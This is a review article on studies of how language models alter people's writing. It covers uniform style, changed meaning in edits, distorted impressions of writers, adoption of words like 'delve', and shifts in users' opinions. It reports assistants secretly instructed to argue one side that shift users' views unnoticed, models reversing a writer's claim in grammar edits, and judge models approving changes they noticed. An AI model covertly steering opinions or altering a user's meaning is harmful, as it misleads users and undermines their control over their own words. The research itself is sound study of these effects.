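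Variety still has to be useful. One of the sample stories from the new method describes a world where "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another". This is less predictable than a story about a girl in a cottage, but it isn't obviously better. The researchers found that their method gave more variety at the same level of quality, but they used the same Qwen model to judge quality, write the tags and label the stories for variety. The method also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on three other sets of prompts, where they measured variety with an embedding model instead.

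The main obstacle for developers is that the tags have to be used from the start of training. With tags only in fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, recovering less than a quarter of the lost variety. The full method recovered 56%.

A company therefore can't add the method to a finished model. It would have to pay for another model to tag the text, then pretrain a new model on it. The largest model in the study learned from 50 billion tokens, whereas developers now use trillions. Casper and Mindermann describe experiments with pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, so a developer would have to invest heavily to find out whether the method works in a leading model.

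## What happens to a user's own text

People often ask a language model to help them word a text or an opinion of their own. If someone has written to a landlord, "I reckon the boiler might be leaking," changing "I reckon" to "I believe" alters the style, while changing "might be" to "is" alters the meaning. The model can also alter the impression the writer makes, even when every claim stays the same, for example by making the letter sound as if a lawyer wrote it.

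### More uniform style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) examines whether models make different people's writing more alike. It covers more than 880,000 texts, most of them from a comparison of writing before and after ChatGPT. It also reports an experiment on 2,000 texts in which models cut the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

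The researchers had three models rewrite 1,000 research abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT's release. They gave each text a complexity score based on features such as its variety of words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then compared how widely the scores varied before and after rewriting. The table shows the change in variance for two of the instructions.

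| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Improve syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Improve syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Improve syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Ten of the twelve changes are statistically significant reductions. Gemini's 16% could be due to chance, and Llama's grammar edits seem to have made the abstracts more varied. Because the researchers compared the same texts before and after rewriting, this is good evidence that these models, all now old, usually make complexity more uniform. However, variance makes the effect look larger because it squares each text's distance from the average. A 50% fall in variance corresponds to a fall of about 29% in the typical distance, and a 21%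 fall to about 11%.

The before-and-after comparison covers 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts from January 2018 onward. In all three, the monthly trend in variance turned more steeply downward after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but variance in the abstracts had already been falling for years. The share of texts that a detector flagged as machine-written predicted later changes in variance for the abstracts and stories, but not for the news articles.

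None of this shows that language models caused the decline. Other changes after November 2022, such as in who posts on Reddit or what computer scientists write about, could have had the same effect. The prediction test for the stories also used 20 months of past values, though only 24 months of data followed the launch.

Style can also shift towards the habits of one group. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

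Indian and American pieces on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had become more like the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions in one country with writers who had none in the other. The suggestions had small effects in both directions, bringing Indian writing closer to Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations and American writing closer to Indians' by 0.12.

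The suggestions affected content too. One Indian participant without them described a Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg, served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who had suggestions, praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". Missing details like these can't explain the whole shift, because it also appeared in the emails, which were not about food or festivals. A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 83% of the emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. The suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian pieces, so better grammar doesn't explain the shift either.

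The results are less certain than the published p-values imply, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them. Indian participants took more of their text from the model, 53% compared with 42%, which may explain part of the difference between the countries.

### Changed meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) argues that models change what people say as well as how they say it. The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these 55, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the 45 people without a model, a relative increase equivalent to a rise from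 30% to 51%, for example.

Participants were randomly assigned to have access to the model or not, but those with access chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing everyone in the group of 55 with everyone in the group of 45 would have avoided this problem. The published questionnaires also contain no question about participants' views on money and happiness, so nobody can tell whether a neutral essay misrepresented its writer.

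A second study avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise the same first drafts under five instructions, with and without the feedback. They measured the change in meaning as the distance between the embeddings of the draft and the revision. The students' revisions changed the meaning a little, in many directions, while the models' revisions usually changed it more and in a shared direction, often towards support for self-driving cars.

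The size of the change depended heavily on the instruction. These are the average shifts for GPT-5 mini without the expert's feedback:

| Name in the study | Wording of the instruction | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" | 0.051 |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" | 0.240 |
| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft with more detail and depth" | 0.361 |

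The "minimal" instruction asks for a rewrite, so the large shift it produced doesn't show that models ignore requests for small edits. The paper's most striking claim, that even grammar edits significantly alter meaning, relies on the versions with feedback. That feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning, which conflicted with the request to revise for grammar. When measured with another embedding model, the shift from grammar edits was 0.033 to 0.042 with feedback and only 0.010 to 0.013 without it.

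A small shift can still include a serious mistake. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, and dropped "perhaps" from the conclusion. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) reports that models asked to correct grammar, with no limit on their edits, routinely make changes for fluency too.

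Abdulhai and colleagues then looked at reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, for 2026. A detector had classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews as machine-written. The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one machine-written review. The machine-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, a difference of 0.3 that is given as a full point in the paper's abstract. Human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility.

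Both reviews in each pair assessed the same paper, which makes the comparison fairer, but different people submitted them. A reviewer who has a model write the review might have been more generous, or less interested in clarity, even when writing it alone. These reviews are therefore better evidence of how machine-written judgements differ from human ones than of a model changing a reviewer's mind.

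### What measures of meaning miss

Sourati and colleagues also used embeddings to check meaning, but concluded that rewriting preserved it. In their data, 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. The two teams used different texts and embedding models, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

A more basic difficulty is that an embedding reflects topic, wording and tone at once. Replacing words with formal synonyms throughout an essay can move its embedding without changing any claim, while swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence reverses the argument but may hardly move the embedding. Sourati and colleagues also had four of the paper's authors compare 20 pairs of texts, and the average rating was 2.97 out of 3. But a 3 allowed for "minor differences", and a rater could easily count a lost "perhaps" as minor.

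A language model used as the judge has a similar weakness. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed one qualification in each of 80 short passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the new passage kept the original's meaning, which it never did. They saw each changed sentence twice, first with the rest of the passage untouched and then with the rest reworded. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the change.

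| Judge | Rest untouched | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges missed far more changes when the surrounding prose was new, as it is in most rewrites. Sometimes they noticed a change and approved it anyway, as DeepSeek did with one passage in which it described a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist, which covered certainty, frequency, scope and similar points, removed most of these errors. Kaliutau did not test whether it would also make the judges reject good paraphrases. A user worried about changes in meaning could similarly compare the qualifications in the original and the rewrite one by one.

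### The impression a writer makes

Readers judge the writer as well as the text. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,939 writers in the United Kingdom, who wrote political opinions with and without a model's help, and 11,091 readers, who rated the results. In the main study, 1,501 writers each rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writer edited the model's version until it reflected their opinion.

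Readers who didn't know a model might be involved rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities, and the average rating changed on every one. The table shows four of these changes on a 100-point scale, and how acceptable writers said they would find each one (50 is neutral).

| The text or writer seemed more | Change with a model's help | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
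| Clear | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6) and less angry (−3.7). The odds of readers placing them in a higher education category were 5.3 times as high. Readers' impressions of different writers became more alike, because writers who had seemed least confident from their own text gained about 18 points in confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained about 3.

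The model's help also affected how readers treated the writers and what readers themselves believed. In a game with small sums of real money, 802 new readers entrusted 1.56 pence more, out of 20, to the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. In another experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' own opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both effects were larger for paragraphs in which the model had changed the impression most. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion caused the effects. But the model changed the impression most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the effects may partly be due to the difference between good and poor prose.

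### Why writers chose text they had reason to object to

Writers edited the model's paragraph 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Yet most said they did not want a model to make them seem more extreme. They might not have known that the model would do this, or might have accepted it in exchange for clearer prose.

To separate these explanations, Röttger and colleagues studied another 669 writers and showed some of them a warning before they edited and again before they chose a paragraph. In one version, the researchers warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred, so the researchers think ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That conclusion goes a little too far, because writers who know about the risk can still miss the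 sentence that makes them sound extreme. A general warning doesn't identify that sentence, and writers can't see their paragraph as a stranger would.

The researchers then tried to correct the model itself. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. Their second method used two reward models trained on the readers' ratings. One predicted how readers would place a draft on a scale from 0 (against the proposal) to 100 (for it). The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how readers would place the writer's own paragraph. The assistant wrote ten drafts, and for each a program calculated

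δ = |draft's predicted position − 50| − |writer's predicted position − 50|

A positive δ means the draft seems more extreme than the writer. The program chose the draft with the smallest w|δ|, where the weight w was 0.688 for drafts that seemed more extreme and 0.448 for the rest. The weights differed because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. Suppose the writer's predicted position is 70 and three drafts score 85, 74 and 65. Their δ values are 15, 4 and −5, which become 10.3, 2.8 and 2.2 after weighting. The program picks the draft at 65, although the one at 74 is closer to the writer.

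This cut the extra extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers now preferred the model's paragraph only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. Paragraphs that seem less extreme also tend to seem less confident and less clear, and the method removed about 27% of the gain in each of those qualities, which writers had welcomed. The ten drafts may also have contributed to the drop, since the assistant wrote them in lists of five, and models' answers tend to be worse when they list several at once. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to build less distorting assistants.

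### Whether accepting an edit amounts to control

A natural objection to all these findings is that users can reject what a model writes. Someone who reads an edited paragraph and sends it when they could have changed it seems to have chosen the wording, as they would have with a human editor.

The experiments give this objection some support. Röttger and colleagues' writers had already finished their own paragraph, so they did not choose the model's version just to save effort. In 52% of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better. Heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment noticed that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied as people who wrote alone. People may knowingly accept a less individual text if it serves their purpose.

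However, writers can be wrong about what a text conveys. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that the model's help made the impressions less accurate overall.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 participants to write pieces in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies. For some of these, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft from the participant's notes, and the participant spent at least two minutes editing it to make it their own. Editing moved the drafts towards each participant's own style more than towards other people's, but the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to what the participants wrote alone. The participants still felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unaided writing did.

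Baumler and colleagues measured style with a program, which may detect differences that wedding guests would not notice. If the writer and the audience both recognise the writer's voice, the loss of style may not matter much. It matters more for variety, because each edited text was closer to other participants' edited texts than to its writer's own unaided work.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, and Indian participants changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks. Despite this care, the Indian participants' writing unintentionally became more American overall, which could happen without any single phrase looking American. A writer who checks every suggestion can't see this shift, because it appears only when many people's essays are compared.

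Accepting an edit therefore makes the writer responsible for the text, but it is weak evidence that the text is what the writer wanted. It is better evidence for things the writer can check on the page, such as a wrong fact or a missing "perhaps". Users seem to have more control earlier, when they decide how much of the writing to give the model. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, the average change in impression was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to work from, and 4.8 when it rewrote the writer's own paragraph. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, people who used the model mainly for information and advice wrote essays much like those of people who had no model.

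## Whether people take over the models' words

Words that language models overuse, such as "delve", "showcase" and "intricate", became more common in published English after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Researchers call them marker words. Counting them can't show that people's own language has changed, because a marker word can get into a text in three ways.

Suppose a biologist publishes an abstract with the sentence "We delve into the causes of asthma." A model may have written the whole abstract, or the biologist may have written "We look into the causes" and had a model edit it. The biologist may also have written the sentence unaided, after reading so much machine-written prose that "delve" came to mind first. The published sentence is the same in all three cases, but the biologist has taken over the model's vocabulary only in the third.

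Unscripted speech is better evidence of adoption than published text, because nobody can paste a word into a conversation.

### Scientific papers

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, and "potential" appeared in about five more abstracts out of every 100 than predicted. Nearly all the excess words during the pandemic were about the subject, such as "coronavirus", whereas nearly all those in 2024 were matters of style.

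The researchers then counted abstracts with at least one marker word from a given group. The share was 13.6 percentage points higher than predicted with a group of 291 rarer words, and 13.4 points higher with a group of ten common ones. They concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The true share could be higher, because an abstract that a model edited without adding any of these words doesn't raise the count.

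Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, have since estimated a much higher figure from the full text of 1.2 million papers. If q is the share of papers that contain a marker word, h the share expected from human writing alone and β the share written with a model's help, then

β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts when the earlier trend predicted 33%, so models had helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts. Dividing by 0.67, the share predicted to lack the word, allows for assisted papers that would have contained it anyway. The estimate for full papers that month was 89%, based on groups of markers so large that almost every assisted paper should contain at least one. A paper counts as assisted even if a model edited only one paragraph.

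Neither estimate measures how often people take over the models' words. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell direct use of a model from authors borrowing its words, though they expect borrowing to be much rarer and slower. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) likewise assumes that authors are not imitating the style when it treats its figure as a minimum for direct use. Such estimates could miss a lot of borrowing. Suppose 96% of papers contain a marker word and the old trend predicts 60%. The formula then puts direct use at 90%. If scientists had picked up the words themselves, so that 70% of unaided papers now contained one, the correct figure would be 87%, only about three points lower.

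Authors' disclosures don't help much either. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found marker words 82% above their earlier trend in engineering abstracts, but only 3.7% of a sample of articles from 2025 disclosed using an AI writing tool.

A low count of marker words is ambiguous too. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on a network of question-and-answer sites. Marker words rose by about 29% relative to ordinary words on the sites where people edited answers least, and did not rise on the sites where they edited most. People on the heavily edited sites may have used models less, or edited out the models' words.

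### Web pages

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center in the US, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language web pages through a program that detects machine-written text. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these may not be typical.

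The researchers also counted some features of style on the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Comma before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Marker words, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

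A 1,000-word page in 2026 would therefore contain two or three marker words, up from about one. The "not just X" construction appeared about once in every four such pages, up from once in eleven or twelve.

These increases depend heavily on the starting point. Pages in the first column can have been at most a few months old, so there were probably few of them. From the second half of 2023 onward, marker words rose by only 21% and the "not just X" construction by 26%, while em dashes nearly tripled.

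The Pew study is good evidence of what people now read, but it can't show whether they have changed how they write, because its counts mix human-written and machine-written pages. Removing the pages that the detector flagged would not fully solve this, because the detector relies partly on word choice and might also flag pages by people who had adopted the models' style.

### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

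Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared how often marker words occurred in podcast episodes from before and after 2022. The episodes contained 22 million words of conversation from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Of the 20 marker words that occurred, 14 became more common and six less common. The average rise was about 23%, compared with a statistically insignificant 3% for synonyms such as "explore" and "examine".

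These changes are tiny in everyday terms. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. If podcast guests and hosts speak about 9,000 words an hour, a listener would have heard "delve" about once every 38 hours before and once every 26 hours afterwards. "Surpass" went from about once every 76 hours to once every 31. The rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and "realm", another well-known marker word, became less common.

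The mix of podcasts may explain some of the change. The researchers used equal numbers of episodes from each show in both periods, but episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which often covers AI, became much longer, and their share of the words rose from 21% to 31%. Anderson and colleagues also point out that the use of "align" may have risen because people now talk about aligning AI with human values.

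### What would have happened to "delve" anyway

In a much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) try to estimate how often people would have said these words if ChatGPT had never appeared. The July 2026 revision covers 737,083 hours of talk from 824,634 podcast episodes. To exclude scripted shows, they required at least two speakers who took turns, then used a program trained to recognise spontaneous speech from hesitations, repetitions and similar signs. The program was right about 90% of the time.

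They used the synthetic control method, which economists developed to study the effects of new laws. For "delve", it works as follows:

1. The researchers had GPT models rewrite thousands of texts from before ChatGPT and scored every word by how much more common it became. "Delve" had the highest score.
2. They looked for comparison words that the models neither favoured nor avoided, leaving out close synonyms of "delve". They kept the 100 whose use in podcasts had followed the most similar path over the previous six years.
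3. They gave these words weights that add up to 100%, chosen so that the weighted average matched the use of "delve" before ChatGPT. The largest weights went to "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%) and "convey" (16%).
4. They continued the same weighted average after the release, as an estimate of how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. If the estimate were 25 episodes in every 1,000 and the real number 36, the effect would be 44%.
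5. They repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word. None of them departed from its own estimate as sharply as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below the estimate, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
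|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sport | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Sample from all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The early rise is clear in science and technology and borderline in business. Its size agrees well with Anderson and colleagues' 47% for "delve", which was not distinguishable from chance in their smaller sample. There was no reliable rise in the sample from all categories, so the result does not show that people in general began to say "delve". The early rise peaked in mid-2024 and had disappeared by late 2025, though "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimates.

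"Delve" was an extreme case. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so, and eight became less common. On average, the 36 words rose about 7% a year relative to their estimates, or roughly 11% after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that these words were typically about 50% above their estimates, but that figure is based on each word's peak.

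### An experiment with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change a person's choice of words, which podcasts can't show. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that they had published its plan in advance. Each participant chatted with GPT-4o to work out which of six pictures it had been given, then described that picture aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each pair of ordinary synonyms. For example, it used "mug" and "to repair" with some participants, and "cup" and "to fix" with others.

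During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Finally, when they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

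Because the word each person saw was chosen at random, this is strong evidence that the chatbot caused the difference, but weak evidence of a lasting change. Yakura and colleagues call the effect "entrenchment", but they measured it minutes after the game, in a single session, and acknowledge that this captures only an early signal. The task may also have encouraged copying, since participants described the new pictures for an imagined future player, and it makes sense to reuse a word that has just worked. People may also be less willing to pick up a word like "meticulous", which can sound pompous in conversation, than to say "mug" instead of "cup".

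In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted to the model's style about as much as they would to another person's. A chatbot may therefore influence any one user no more than another person would. But a popular model reaches far more people than one person does, because it repeats the same words, such as "delve", to millions of users.

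### Other explanations for the podcasts

Many marker words were already becoming more common before 2022, as Anderson and colleagues point out, so ChatGPT may have picked up an existing trend. The synthetic control partly accounts for this because the comparison words had followed similar paths. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates. On average, the 36 words showed almost no acceleration after those dates, and the effect was never as large as after the real release. An earlier trend is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though ChatGPT may have strengthened a fashion that people had started.

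It is harder to rule out speakers who read a model's text aloud, and so speak its words without adopting them. This happens elsewhere. PoliticsHome reported that "I rise to speak" appeared 601 times in the British Parliament's official record in roughly the first eight months of 2025, up from 227 in the same months of 2023. One Labour MP told the site that colleagues who open with "I rise to speak in support of" have probably used ChatGPT.

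Yakura and colleagues' filter should remove fully scripted podcasts, but it may miss scripted parts of other episodes. They judged spontaneity from the middle of each episode but seem to have counted words across whole episodes, and an episode counts if it contains a single "delve". A host might read "Today we delve into the science of sleep" from an introduction by ChatGPT and then talk freely for an hour. Removing the ten shows that used "delve" most didn't change the rise, so a few hosts can't be responsible, but many hosts could have occasionally read out text by ChatGPT. Counting only words from the unscripted middle would be a good check.

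### Avoiding words that sound like AI

Some people have stopped using words and habits of style that they associate with models. Zina Ward, who helped investigate why ChatGPT overuses "delve", told the Star Tribune, "When I write 'delve,' I change it." A writer for McGill University describes giving up dashes, semicolons and groups of three for fear of AI detectors. Models influence these people's language too, but in a direction away from the models' own style.

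It is hard to measure how common such avoidance is, because the models have changed too. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to decline in the abstracts of research preprints in April 2024, just after researchers publicly linked them to ChatGPT. They favour avoidance as the explanation, arguing that a new model would have taken longer to have an effect. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, favours changes in the models as the explanation for a similar decline, because only some of the marker words became less common.

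Both explanations are probably right in part. The free version of ChatGPT still used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so a change of model can't easily explain the start of the decline. Later models then made it steeper. When Yakura and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" were about 380 times as high as in the human originals. The odds were 40 times as high with GPT-4o, and lower than in the originals with GPT-5. Even where authors did cause the decline, many may have just deleted "delve" from a model's draft, which is weak evidence of the words they would choose themselves.

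Podcasts offer a slightly better test. In the sample from all categories, use of "delve" fell to 35% below the level estimated from trends before 2022, which suggests that some speakers now avoid the word. If they had merely stopped meeting it in machine-written text, its use should have returned to the estimated level. However, the result is only just statistically significant, and such estimates become less reliable with each year.

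People can only avoid the words they recognise as signs of AI. In Geng and Trotta's data, "significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common after "delve" had begun to decline. ChatGPT favours all three words, but "significant" and "additionally" are so ordinary that few readers would take them as a sign of AI.

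## Whether models change what users think

A person can pick up a word such as "delve" from a model without changing their opinions. Whether models also change users' opinions depends on which opinion a study measures and why the model favours one side.

### Three opinions and three kinds of slant

A study that looks only at what people write with a language model can't tell whether their own opinions changed, either soon afterwards or in the longer term. Suppose a woman with no firm view on a new road toll writes a post about it with an assistant that suggests the next few words, and the post supports the toll. She may have accepted the suggestions only because they were convenient. If she tells a survey the same afternoon that she supports the toll, her own opinion seems to have changed too, but she may not still support it a month later.

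The assistant's slant can also have different origins. A default lean is the slant a model has when nobody has asked for one, including biases from training. In most experiments, researchers use hidden instructions to make an apparently ordinary assistant argue for one side. In persuasion experiments, they tell the model to change the person's mind. Most users encounter only the default lean, which these experiments have tested least.

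### Writing with a slanted assistant

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media is good and to the other that it is bad. The researchers measured both the views expressed in the text and the participants' opinions afterwards.

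Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The average opinion in the text moved by half a standard deviation.

The writers' own opinions changed less. In a survey later in the same session, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. With a shift of 0.22, a randomly chosen person from the favourable group would be more positive about social media than a randomly chosen person who had written alone about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant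 had no effect. A single survey question is a noisier measure than five judged sentences, which could make the effect on opinion look smaller than it was.

Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish quickly, and convenience seems to explain part of the effect on the text, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

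Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only after the task what they had thought beforehand, because people asked in advance might have felt bound to stick to their answers. The answers differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant. The researchers had assigned the groups at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. The difference could be chance, but some people may have come to believe they had always thought what the assistant helped them write.

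Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

In March 2026 several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total. They again chose which side the model's suggestions favoured and measured opinions straight after the writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those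 who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because these people chose to refuse the suggestions. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused were probably less favourable to testing from the start, so the comparison would understate the shift.

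The other experiment added the missing earlier measurement by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the task. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. People who saw them moved from their earlier position towards the one the suggestions favored, while people who wrote alone did not. The weeks-long gap came before the writing, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted.

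Roughly three quarters of participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci and colleagues so warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in views. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. General warnings had also failed in Röttger and colleagues' study of political paragraphs. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the suggestions.

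### How suggestions shape an argument

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write. They had 19 people write about social media with a similarly slanted assistant, then showed each person a replay of the session and asked what they had been thinking. This part of the study did not measure whether their opinions changed.

In classical theories of writing, people search their memory for ideas and then put them into words. The participants began this way, but a suggestion appeared as soon as they stopped to think. One of them said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort than forming a view of their own. Many accepted anything that did not contradict their beliefs. One participant had planned to write mostly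 about the benefits of social media, but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". After accepting a sentence, people often reworded it or added an example from their own lives, which made the assistant's idea feel like theirs.

Suggestions sometimes influenced participants even when they rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so its suggestions still determined their topic.

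Participants nevertheless felt in full control, because they could reject or edit any sentence. One participant saw that the text had moved away from an originally neutral position and was happy with that. Participants did control the sentences on the screen, but a writer can't accept or reject an argument that the assistant never offers.

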